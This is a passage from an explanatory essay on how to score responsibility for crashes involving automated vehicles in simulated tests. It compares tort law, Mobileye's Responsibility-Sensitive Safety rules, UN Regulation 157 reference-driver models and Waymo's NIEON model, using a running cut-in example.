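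Tesla's supporters say the verdict punishes a company for including one safety feature without adding several more. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane would have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there, and other drivers might then have hit them from behind. This objection has some force against automatic braking, but not against the other two proposed features, because neither a camera pointed at the driver nor a limit on where Autopilot works would make a car brake unnecessarily.

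### The two cut-ins in court

In the wide-gap version of the cut-in, the agent and the other driver were both careless. The other driver cut in without warning, and the agent did nothing, although even a human would have had time to avoid the crash. Each breach was a but-for cause, and a rear-end collision is the kind of harm that made each breach careless. The agent's failure does not relieve the other driver of liability, because anyone who cuts in can foresee that the driver behind may be slow to brake. If a jury assigned 30% of the fault to the agent and 70% to the other driver, the agent would be charged 30 for a loss of 100. Under the old doctrine of last clear chance, the agent might have been charged the full 100.

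In the narrow-gap version, the agent's failure to brake was still a breach, since a reasonable person would have tried to brake. But a human with a 1.5-second delay would have crashed anyway, so by a human standard the breach did not cause the collision, and the agent probably bears no fault for it.

The agent may still be liable for making the crash worse. The Restatement divides a loss by cause before applying percentages of fault. Braking after that delay would have reduced the impact energy by 45%. If the loss of 100 is proportional to impact energy, 55 would have occurred even with a careful human driving, and only the other driver is responsible for that part. The agent and the other driver both caused the remaining 45, so an agent with 30% of the fault is responsible for 13.5.

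### Human reflexes or the machine's own

The agent avoids most of the blame in the narrow-gap version only because the standard of care assumes human abilities. A reaction within about 1.1 seconds would have prevented the narrow-gap crash, and one within about 1.7 seconds would have prevented the wide-gap crash. Lawyers disagree about which abilities the standard should assume.

In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen and Philip Koopman would give a "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human one and make the manufacturer answerable for any breach. The computer would be negligent whenever a person who drove the same way would be. Judges and juries already know how to apply this test, and an injured pedestrian would not have to pay experts to find the fault in millions of lines of code. The test also stops a company from using poor sensors as an excuse.

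The argument for a higher standard starts from existing law. Under the Restatement, a person's exceptional skills are among the circumstances a court considers, so it can expect more of a professional racing driver in a skid than of an ordinary motorist. A machine that watches every direction at once and never gets tired has exceptional abilities too. If it could have prevented a death at no extra cost, it seems odd to excuse it because a person could not have. Product liability already works this way to some extent. The *Benavides* plaintiffs compared the Model S with a better-designed car, not a human driver, and Tesla defended its car as the state of the art for 2019.

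However, judging each system by its own abilities has a serious drawback, because a company could reduce its liability by building a car that reacts more slowly. Suppose one company's car normally reacts in half a second and another's in a second and a half, and both fail to brake in the narrow-gap cut-in. Only the faster-reacting car would be at fault, because only it could have prevented the crash.

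A standard based on what a good automated system of the time can do avoids this, because the slower car would have to meet it too. Ryan Abbott extends the idea to human drivers in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He would first apply ordinary negligence to computers that replace people, but once computers became the safer drivers, courts would hold humans to the computer's standard as well. Many drivers would then be negligent because they have ordinary human reflexes. Mark Geistfeld, in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), focuses on overall safety rather than a single crash. He suggests that a manufacturer could satisfy its duty to design a reasonably safe vehicle by showing before sale that its cars perform at least twice as safely as conventional ones.

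The human standard works best as a minimum. Lacking a human ability, such as reading a police officer's hand signals, does not excuse an agent, because reasonable care includes staying out of situations one can't handle. A person with poor night vision has to avoid driving in the dark, and the same applies to a robotaxi that sees poorly at night. Above that minimum, scoring each run once with a human's reaction delay and once with a good machine's would show where the blame for a crash depends on the choice of standard.

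### What does not carry over from the courtroom

Under the Restatement, juries consider the nature of each party's conduct, including its awareness of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection to the harm. There is no formula for combining these factors. The *Benavides* jurors did not have to explain why they set Tesla's share at 33% and not 20% or 50%, and a second jury might have chosen either of those figures. An evaluator who compares dozens of systems needs the same conduct to receive the same score every time, and one verdict is not evidence that juries can do that.

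The percentages also depend on how the other party behaved. An agent that fails to brake might be assigned 30% of the fault if the other driver swerved in without looking, and all of it if that driver had signalled and changed lanes lawfully. This improves on the Shapley value, which ignores the difference. But an agent that meets more reckless drivers will be assigned smaller percentages for equally bad driving, so scores are comparable only if every system faces the same drivers.

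Tort law also exists to compensate victims, and several of its rules make little sense when there is no victim. Joint and several liability protects an injured bystander when one defendant cannot pay, which is little reason to raise an agent's safety score from 30 to 100. Damages also depend on luck. If nobody had parked beside the road in Key Largo, McGee could have made the same mistakes with the same car without causing any deaths or injuries for which he and Tesla would share responsibility. An evaluator would catch such failures by recording breaches in every run, including those that end without harm.

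Evaluators have a clear advantage over courts because someone who runs a simulation has the complete record. In October 2025, according to Electrek, the judge in *Benavides* sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an outside researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. But even a complete record doesn't define careful driving. A jury can decide what counts as careful after the crash, while an evaluator who wants consistent scores has to write down a definition before the test begins.

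## Rules that fix each driver's duties in advance

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has tried to write such a definition for driving. In 2017 its researchers published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for how much distance a driver must keep and what the driver must do when that distance becomes too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care. They wanted its verdicts to agree with human judgment, a car that follows it to be able to merge and change lanes without blocking traffic, and engineers to be able to prove that the car follows it.

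An evaluator can apply such rules to a recording of positions and speeds, and two evaluators who use the same settings will reach the same verdict.

### Five rules of common sense

RSS starts from five informal rules:

1. Do not hit another car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
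5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

Under the third rule, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop. The fifth rule can override traffic law. Mobileye says a self-driving car should swerve across a lane line to miss an object that suddenly appears, as long as it does not hit something else.

The fourth rule is hard to make precise. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes a child who runs out from behind a parked car at 10 km/h. The approaching car's camera first sees the child when the car is less than 0.3 m from the child's path, but even at 1 m/s a car needs more than 0.4 m to stop. A driver who always allowed for such a child would have to drive slower than 1 m/s, even when passing 5 m to the side of the parked cars. Mobileye therefore excuses a car if it was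 travelling at a reasonable speed, did not accelerate once the child was visible, braked, and was slower on average than the child between the child becoming visible and the collision.

### The minimum following distance

The formula for the first rule comes from a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The driver behind takes time to respond, and may be accelerating until then, before braking moderately to a stop. The distance is safe if the rear car still stops short of the front one.

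Let *v*₁ be the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the front car at a rate of at most *B*. While its driver is responding, the rear car travels *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v*₁ + *a*ρ. It then needs (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) to stop. The front car needs *v*₂²/(2*B*), which the rear driver can subtract. The minimum safe distance is therefore

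*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*)

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose the response time is 0.5 s, the maximum acceleration is 3 m/s², and the two braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s². In the cut-in example, the agent under test drives at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s. The agent would cover 15.4 m while responding and another 124.0 m while braking from 31.5 m/s. The other car would stop in 25 m. The safe distance is 15.4 + 124.0 − 25 = 114.4 m, so both the 24 m gap and the 18 m gap are far too short. With these settings, RSS is stricter than the two-second rule that human drivers learn. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s would have to stay 83 m apart, compared with 60 m under the two-second rule.

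A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance, which allows for both cars steering towards each other during the response time and then stopping their sideways movement. A situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes, for example, are too close lengthwise but are in no danger while each keeps to its lane.

### Two versions of the paper, two verdicts on the cut-in

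In the October 2017 version, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assigned blame by looking back to the "blame time", when the situation became dangerous. A blame function then determined who had caused the danger. If one car cut in too close to another that was keeping to its lane, the function assigned no blame to the second car. Under this version, the agent is blameless in both cut-ins, although it never braked.

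By October 2018, the researchers had rewritten the definitions. They now call the moment when a situation becomes dangerous the "danger threshold". From then on, each driver must make a proper response, which is a set of limits on braking and steering. The limits depend on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the distance ahead, the rear driver must brake at a rate of at least *b* after the response time. If it was the sideways distance, whoever is moving sideways must stop doing so.

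In the cut-in, the cars were already too close lengthwise, so the sideways limits apply. The agent complies without doing anything because it is not moving sideways, while the other driver violates the limits by continuing to move over. So far the verdict is the same as in 2017.

The 2018 version adds a duty to compensate for other people's mistakes. If another driver has not followed the proper response and a "legal evasive manoeuvre" exists, the agent must carry one out. The manoeuvre must prevent a collision, assuming the other driver carries on as before, and end the danger within a planning time, *T*. The agent may brake at up to 8 m/s², and its manoeuvre must respect its basic duties to every other car. Hard braking is consistent with those duties because drivers behind must be ready for braking up to that limit.

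Braking at 8 m/s² removes the 10 m/s difference in speed within 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m, so it would prevent the crash even with the narrow gap. The definition gives a response time to the other driver but not to the agent. The other driver may move sideways for 0.5 s after the danger threshold, within a limit on sideways acceleration, before breaking any rule. The agent's duty to evade may therefore begin half a second after it could first perceive the cut-in. The table shows the effect of this delay for braking at 8 m/s² and for gentler braking at 4 m/s², which needs 12.5 m.

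| Agent starts braking | Gap left (wide / narrow) | Braking at 8 m/s² prevents | Braking at 4 m/s² prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 24 m / 18 m | Both crashes | Both crashes |
| After 0.5 s | 19 m / 13 m | Both crashes | Both crashes |
| After 1 s | 14 m / 8 m | Both crashes | Wide-gap crash only |
| After 1.5 s | 9 m / 3 m | Wide-gap crash only | Neither |

Hard braking would prevent both crashes even if the agent took its own 0.5 s to respond once the duty began. If the rule instead allowed a human response time of 1.5 s, the narrow-gap agent would not have the duty.

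It could also escape if *T* were short. The manoeuvre must restore a safe distance, not just avoid contact. In the narrow-gap version, two seconds of full braking would leave the agent travelling at 14 m/s, 14 m behind the other car, and the safe distance would have fallen to about 12 m. If *T* were one second, legal braking could not end the danger in time, so the agent would have to evade only if it could steer clear.

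The better reading of the 2018 version is that it holds both drivers responsible in both cut-ins, provided that *T* is long enough. A later passage holds an agent responsible if it "did not comply" with the constraints of the proper response, and the definition makes the evasive manoeuvre part of that response. A company could argue that these constraints are only the basic limits, since the paper often uses the word for those, but then the fifth rule would have no effect on responsibility.

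Mobileye's own discussion of cut-ins is milder. It blames the driver who cuts in too close and expects the other driver to make a "minimal evasive effort", with moderate braking. It describes this effort as a precaution against situations in which responsibility might be shared, which suggests that a driver who makes no effort may share it. If "moderate" means 4 m/s² and the agent has its own response time, the agent could have avoided only the wide-gap crash.

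Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), several drivers can be responsible for one crash, but RSS doesn't specify each driver's share. An evaluator who wants to divide the harm needs another method, such as comparative fault or the Shapley value.

### When the driver with priority takes all the blame

Some RSS verdicts are more one-sided than a jury's would be. Suppose a driver pulls out of a side road without right of way, but far enough ahead for an approaching car to stop. The approaching driver doesn't brake and hits the car in front. Under RSS, only the approaching driver is to blame, because the driver who pulled out had no further duty once in front at a safe distance.

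Mobileye concedes that people would often also blame the driver who pulls out. It replies that RSS will never clear a self-driving car that people would find at fault, because a self-driving car won't insist on its priority. This holds when the self-driving car is the one approaching. When it is the one that pulls out, RSS clears it even though, by Mobileye's own account, people would often give it some of the blame. An evaluator could correct for this by scoring failures to give way separately.

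### What the proof guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every driver always makes the proper response, no two cars will collide. Two cars cannot collide while their situation is not dangerous. When it becomes dangerous, both drivers make the proper response, and the safe distances are long enough that the danger ends, or the cars stop closing in on each other, before they touch. The same argument applies each time the situation becomes dangerous again.

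The proof extends from two cars to a whole road because a driver's duties to different cars never conflict. Each duty limits acceleration, so a driver who obeys the strictest limit obeys them all. The researchers had to choose the duties carefully to avoid conflicts. If drivers also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, a driver behind a braking car might have to speed up and slow down at once.

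In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked part of the argument with KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about systems that combine software and physical motion. They proved that cars obeying the lengthwise rules never collide, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible, because starting slightly closer can lead to a collision in the worst case. They left the sideways rules, on which the cut-in depends, to future research.

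The proof means that when two cars in plain view of each other collide, at least one of them broke a rule, so a scorer can always hold someone responsible. This is no longer true when something blocks the view. Suppose a driver is following another car at a proper distance when that car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stationary car that the driver cannot avoid. The following driver was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The driver who swerved did break a rule, but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues admit that it is unclear whom to blame.

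The guarantee also depends on other drivers following the rules. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the rules as a contract in which each driver relies on the others to comply. A car that follows the rules can still be hit, although under RSS it would not be responsible. The proof also doesn't cover cases where the car ahead stops more abruptly than *B* allows, such as Hasuo's example of a car struck by a comet.

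Hasuo adds that researchers have to write and prove the rules separately for each of the many kinds of driving situation. Mobileye tested its rules against a list of 37 situations that precede 99.4% of crashes involving cars and other light vehicles in the United States. But it left out those that involve no conflict with another road user, such as mechanical failures and loss of control.

### Who chooses the numbers

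The verdict can depend on the values someone chooses for the formulas, even though the formulas look objective. In the cut-in example, raising the agent's minimum braking rate from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the safe distance from 114 m to 73 m. Suppose the other car had changed lanes 90 m ahead of the agent, and the agent had still never braked. The other driver's cut-in would be reckless under the lower rate, but under the higher rate it would be proper and the agent alone would be responsible for the crash.

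Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if *B* is too low, real drivers will sometimes brake harder than the model allows, and the proof will not apply. If *B* is very high, cars will have to keep enormous distances. At the extreme, a driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow. The researchers want regulators to set the values, with different ones for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads. This would stop a company from choosing values that make its own cars look good, but the regulator would still have to decide how much risk is reasonable.

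Standards bodies have taken up part of this task. IEEE 2846, issued in 2022 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), covers a set of common driving situations. For each, it lists the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that a safety model must take into account, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It does not set the values, so two companies can both follow the standard while making different assumptions about braking, and an evaluator who compares their cars still has to choose one set of numbers for both. Mobileye reports that an industry alliance in China went further and approved a standard that uses RSS to define the minimum safe distance, the dangerous situation and the proper response.

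### Brakes, ice and faulty sensors

Even with agreed values, a driver may not know how well either car can brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined RSS. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded the study and employed Weast. A car's braking ability depends on its tyres and brakes, the slope and bends of the road, and the surface under each wheel. The car ahead may brake on a cleared strip of road while the one behind slides on ice.

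They calculated the safe distance between two cars that both travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of 0.5 s. It ranged from 1.4 m, when the rear car had excellent brakes and the front car very poor ones, to 727 m, when the rear car was on ice and the front car had excellent grip. No single distance is both safe and practical in all these conditions.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still braking, because it compares only where they come to rest. Suppose the agent can brake at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at only 4 m/s², with the other values as in the cut-in example. The formula gives a safe distance of 27.4 m, but the cars would collide before stopping unless they started at least 28.7 m apart. The original proof excludes such cases by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and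 colleagues instead cover them by adding a term for the moment when the two cars' speeds are equal.

To handle uncertain braking, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry motorway or steep icy hill. Engineers can prove safety within each set, but the car must then identify which set it is in. They concede that this may look like moving the uncertainty around. The approach lets a car follow closely on a dry road without ignoring ice, but the safety guarantee no longer holds if the car mistakes ice for wet tarmac.

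This criticism is less serious for an evaluator than for a driver, because someone who runs a simulation knows the friction under every wheel and how hard each car can brake. The evaluator still has to decide whether to judge the agent by those facts or by what it could reasonably have known.

Sensing errors raise the same choice. An agent can obey every RSS rule in the world as it perceives it and still hit a car it never detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect any object. If each system fails in one hour out of about 30,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could then check each system's failure rate with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. But the failures may not be independent, since the same conditions might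 defeat both systems, and Koopman and colleagues warn of correlated failures. An evaluator can avoid excusing poor perception by applying the rules to the true positions of the cars.

### Labelling fault in simulated tests

RSS can be used to judge past events. The 2018 paper states when a driver is responsible for an accident, and Hasuo lists liability among the first uses that people pursued for RSS. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS cannot be used this way because it does not address the philosophical notion of responsibility. This criticism is fair in a narrower sense, because RSS can show whether each driver kept to the rules but does not measure how much each contributed to the harm.

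RSS can also help score runs in which nothing went wrong. Hasuo describes a safety score based on how far a car stays above or falls below the safe distance at each moment. Strauss and Mitsch derived a monitor from their proofs and tested it on a simulated rear car with a faulty controller. The monitor raised an alarm when the car should have begun its proper response, while there was still time to prevent the crash. An evaluator could use such a monitor to find breaches in every run.

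However, an agent can be in danger without having done anything wrong. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) classifies situations as safe or dangerous from the tested car's point of view, because the tester does not control the other vehicles. An agent therefore counts as in danger as soon as another driver cuts in close ahead of it. An evaluator who penalized it for every dangerous moment would be blaming it for other drivers' behaviour.

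The long safe distances are also a drawback when searching for difficult tests. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating critical driving situations, calls the distances "intentionally conservative". It replaces them with a limit that assumes cars react instantly and brake as hard as they physically can. If both cars in the cut-in example could brake at 8 m/s² without delay, the RSS formula would give 31 m instead of 114 m. Both gaps are still shorter than 31 m, so if the other driver had cut in and then braked fully, the agent could not have stopped in time.

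Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, used RSS to check whether collisions in simulated city traffic were the tested system's fault. They trained a simulated car to provoke collisions and found that a driver following RSS would have avoided 97.1% of them. Two models of a careful human driver, one of them from United Nations rules, would have avoided 88.7% and 79.7%. All three models would have avoided the same 73.8%, and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the tested system was at fault depends on which model the evaluator chooses.

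The 97.1% is also not the share of collisions for which RSS would hold the tested system solely responsible, because Xiao and colleagues asked only whether a better driver could have avoided the crash. They did not ask whether the simulated car had first broken a rule by cutting in too close. Under the October 2017 version of RSS, a tested car that was keeping to its lane would not have been to blame for a crash caused by such a reckless cut-in.

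## Comparing the agent with a competent human

Xiao and colleagues asked whether a careful driver would have avoided each simulated collision. An evaluator can base a scoring rule entirely on that question and hold the agent under test responsible only for harms that a competent and careful human in its place would have prevented. This requires a reference driver, a mathematical model of such a human. The evaluator reruns the scene with the reference driver in the agent's position. If the reference driver crashes too, the evaluator counts the collision as unpreventable and assigns the agent no responsibility for it.

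Unlike a fault filter, this rule can count a crash against the agent even when another driver made a mistake. A driver who cuts in without looking may deserve most of the blame, but the crash still counts against the agent if a careful human would have braked in time. The evaluator doesn't have to decide who broke which duty, as under RSS, or set percentages of fault, as a jury does.

### Preventable and unpreventable crashes

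Regulators already use reference drivers to approve automated driving systems for motorways. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic with a barrier. Such a system must not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

An annex applies this duty to cut-ins, to sudden braking by the car ahead, and to cut-outs, where the car ahead suddenly leaves the lane and may reveal a slower or stationary vehicle. Variants of each situation differ in speed, gap and sideways movement, and simulating a competent and careful driver shows which are preventable. The annex offers two models of that driver as guidance.

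The main text also has a fixed rule for cut-ins by a slower car that holds its speed. The system must avoid the collision if the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before its front wheel was 0.3 m over the line, and if the time to collision at that point was more than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second, and the time to collision is the gap divided by *v*. The formula allows for a delay of 0.35 s followed by braking at 6 m/s². For the 10 m/s difference in the running example, the threshold is 1.18 s.

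In the narrow-gap version, the time to collision is 1.8 s when the agent can first perceive the cut-in. After the required 0.72 s of visible movement, it is at most 1.08 s, so the rule does not apply. In the wide-gap version, the time to collision starts at 2.4 s, and the rule applies if the wheel reaches the 0.3 m point within about 1.2 s. A slower lane change falls outside the rule because less time remains when the wheel reaches that point, even though the agent has had longer to see the car. The general duty to avoid preventable collisions still covers that case.

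### Model 1, step by step

The regulation's "performance model 1" is a driver who can brake but not steer. The driver ignores normal wandering within a lane and reacts only when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. Braking begins only if the time to collision is below 2 s, and takes 0.6 s to reach its full strength of about 7.6 m/s².

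Suppose the agent in the running example could first perceive the cut-in when the other car left this wandering zone. The table shows how much of the gap the reference driver would use at each stage.

| Stage | Duration | Gap used |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Building up to full braking | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
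| Total | 2.8 s | About 21 m |

The 2 s condition makes no difference here, because even in the wide-gap version the time to collision has fallen to 1.25 s by the end of the delay.

With a gap of 24 m, the reference driver avoids the crash with about 3 m to spare, so the crash is preventable and counts against the agent. With a gap of 18 m, the reference driver hits the other car at 6.7 m/s, so the crash does not count against the agent, even though it never braked. A careful human would also have crashed, but with 55% less impact energy than the agent. A rule that only sorts crashes into preventable and unpreventable does not capture that difference, unless the evaluator separately counts the extra harm against the agent, as a court might.

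For cut-outs, the model classifies the situation as dangerous when the agent is less than two seconds behind whatever the departing car has revealed. For sudden braking, perception starts once the car ahead decelerates at more than 5 m/s². In the regulation's simulations, which cover speeds up to 60 km/h, a driver who follows two seconds behind can avoid hitting a car that brakes at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²).

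### A driver who brakes before the emergency

Good drivers often ease off when a car in the next lane starts to drift, long before they need to brake hard. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) argue in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that the two models then in Regulation 157 left this out, because their drivers either did nothing or braked fully. They make the same criticism of RSS. Their alternative, developed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which is now the regulation's "performance model 2". It uses fuzzy logic to rate danger on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of yes or no, and brakes in proportion to the rating.

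For a cut-in, the model first checks the other car's sideways motion. It compares the time the other car would take to reach the agent at its current sideways speed with the time the agent would take to get completely past it, plus a margin of 0.1 s. With a 24 m gap, two cars 4.5 m long and a closing speed of 10 m/s, passing takes (24 + 9)/10 = 3.3 s, so the threshold is 3.4 s. If the other car is 1.5 m to the side, the model identifies a risk even at a sideways speed of only 0.5 m/s, because the car would reach the agent in 3 s.

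The model then measures the danger ahead in two ways. The proactive measure is based on whether the agent could stop in time if the other car braked hard. At the speeds in the running example, the model brakes gently once the gap is below about 110 m, and its braking rises to a comfortable 4 m/s² by about 71 m. The critical measure is based on whether the agent, after a 0.75 s delay, could still match the other car's speed before reaching it. That takes 7.5 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 20 m with comfortable braking and 7.5 + 10²/(2 × 6) = 15.8 m with the model's maximum of 6 m/s². As the gap shrinks from 20 m to 15.8 m, the critical measure rises from 0 to 1 and the braking rises from 4 to 6 m/s².

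The Fuzzy Safety Model therefore avoids the wide-gap crash without an emergency stop. In the narrow-gap version, it needs 18.1 m, including the distance it travels while the braking builds up. If it starts at the same moment as model 1, it is about 15 cm short of the room it needs and touches the other car at 1.3 m/s. If it reacts to the drift even a twentieth of a second sooner, it doesn't crash, and the agent becomes answerable for the collision. Whether the agent is held responsible can thus depend on which reference driver from the annex it is compared with.

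### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Mattas and colleagues compared their Fuzzy Safety Model with RSS and the two models then in the regulation. They found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable cases, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model classified real traffic best. These results led to the model's inclusion in the proposal to amend the regulation. But the traffic was everyday motorway driving, which contains few emergencies.

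Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the regulation's two current models on emergencies. They took 38 near-crashes from an American study that had put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, a slower car cut in and the volunteer braked to avoid it. The researchers worked out each car's path from the video, then removed the volunteer's reaction by holding the speed of the volunteer's car constant from the moment it began to slow down. They let each model drive from there while the other car repeated its recorded movements.

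Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The real drivers had avoided a crash in all 24, but Model 1 crashed in three of them. It braked in 34 events and was later than the human in 27, with a median delay of half a second across the 34. The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes and braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 s across all 38.

In model 1's three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model takes 1.15 s to respond, however urgent the situation is. By then, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s has barely reached the lane line, but the centre of a car drifting at 1.5 m/s has already crossed it. People tend to respond faster when a conflict develops quickly, so an evaluator who relied on model 1 would excuse an agent for crashes that ordinary drivers avoided.

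The Fuzzy Safety Model may err in the other direction. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues describe how this could lead to unfair verdicts. Suppose a car drifts slightly towards the agent's lane, then swerves into it a second or two later. A model that slowed down at the first drift avoids the crash, so the evaluator judges the crash preventable, but even a careful human might have ignored the drift and been unable to avoid the swerve.

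Because the researchers selected near-crashes, every human in the sample had avoided a crash, which puts any model compared with them at a disadvantage. The effect is probably small, since only 3 of the 685 recorded cut-ins the sample was drawn from were crashes. The volunteers were probably not unusually skilled either. Two-thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average drivers, or worse, than to competent and careful ones, so a model of a careful driver should have done better than they did. Three crashes are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and the recorded cars could not adjust to make room for a model that braked late, but the fixed delay is a clear defect in model 1.

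Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) ran cut-in tests to see whether the Fuzzy Safety Model could also grade preventable situations by difficulty, and report that it did so effectively. Grading would let an evaluator distinguish an agent that fails in a barely preventable cut-in from one that fails in an easily preventable one.

### A driver who never looks away

Waymo uses a more demanding reference driver for its own tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", which represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. No one drives like this all the time, since everyone sometimes looks away to adjust a control or reach for something.

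The model's response time comes from data on people who were looking at the road when a conflict began. Response time is shorter when the surprising event unfolds faster, so the model accounts for urgency, unlike model 1. The reference driver can also steer. Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then gives the reference driver the best of the three outcomes, although a human would have to choose without knowing which would work.

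In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's surprising action. This suggests that attention alone could prevent much of the harm from other people's mistakes. Many crashes that look like the other driver's fault are therefore preventable by this standard.

Waymo compares totals instead of deciding whether to excuse each crash. For each group of similar conflicts, such as vehicles crossing the car's path, its software must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the reference driver. A collision that neither could avoid adds equally to both totals. If the software avoids a crash that the reference driver can't, that success can offset a failure elsewhere in the same group. This method gives the software credit for doing better than a human, but it can hide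 a failure that a human would have avoided. Kusano and colleagues use many small groups to limit this problem and say that beating the reference driver in every variation is not practical.

The collision count leaves out crashes in which the Waymo was stationary or hit only from behind, but the injury count includes them. Neither count covers a crash with a third vehicle after the Waymo swerves or stops to avoid the original danger. The company also sets the reference driver's response time, which is stricter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. It says it keeps tightening these targets, but an outside evaluator would want to set them independently.

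### The rules adopted in June 2026

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for systems that handle the entire driving task. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, such a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation, which each country may write into its own law, in whole or in part, and UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do.

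According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the new draft Global Technical Regulation requires that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" but sets no numerical performance requirements, so it has no formula like the one for cut-ins. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Regulators can audit the safety case and ask for more tests.

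A system must also respond to objects and events relevant to its driving and, when it can't avoid a collision, aim to make it less severe. As Sidley quotes them, neither duty has an exception for dangers that other people create. An agent that saw the narrow-gap cut-in and did nothing would therefore breach both, even if the crash was unavoidable. But the quoted wording doesn't specify how much carelessness the system must expect from other road users before a danger appears.

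Officials are still working out what "cause" and "competent" mean in practice. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Clarification on crash causation* (2026) summarizes a proposal that would require a manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during its real-world tests. If its system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had fixed the problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* contains another proposal, which would stop treating every collision as a failure to meet the requirements, because the system does not cause some collisions and cannot avoid others.

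A third proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept, whether or not it uses a reference driver, and regulators would not presume that any one approach is better. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

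This flexibility suits city driving, which involves far more kinds of conflict than motorway driving. It also lets two companies judge the same crash against different imaginary drivers, much as they can choose different braking values under IEEE 2846.

### Human limits as an excuse

The main objection to this approach is that it excuses a machine for failing to do what it could easily have done. Model 1 needs 21 m to avoid the running example's crash, and it travels 11.5 m of that while perceiving the risk and moving a foot to the brake. A machine with the same brakes and a half-second delay would need only 14.5 m, so it could prevent the narrow-gap crash with room to spare. If the score is zero whether or not the machine prevents the crash, a developer has no reason to use its faster reactions, and the people in the other car would not benefit from them.

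Regulation 157 acknowledges that a system may be able to prevent some crashes that a human could not. It also requires a system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. This requirement is close to RSS's fifth rule and does not mention human ability. The human comparison is therefore only a minimum, but it is the easiest part to enforce, because the annex gives an approval authority a way to calculate what a human could have prevented but no way to calculate what a machine could have prevented.

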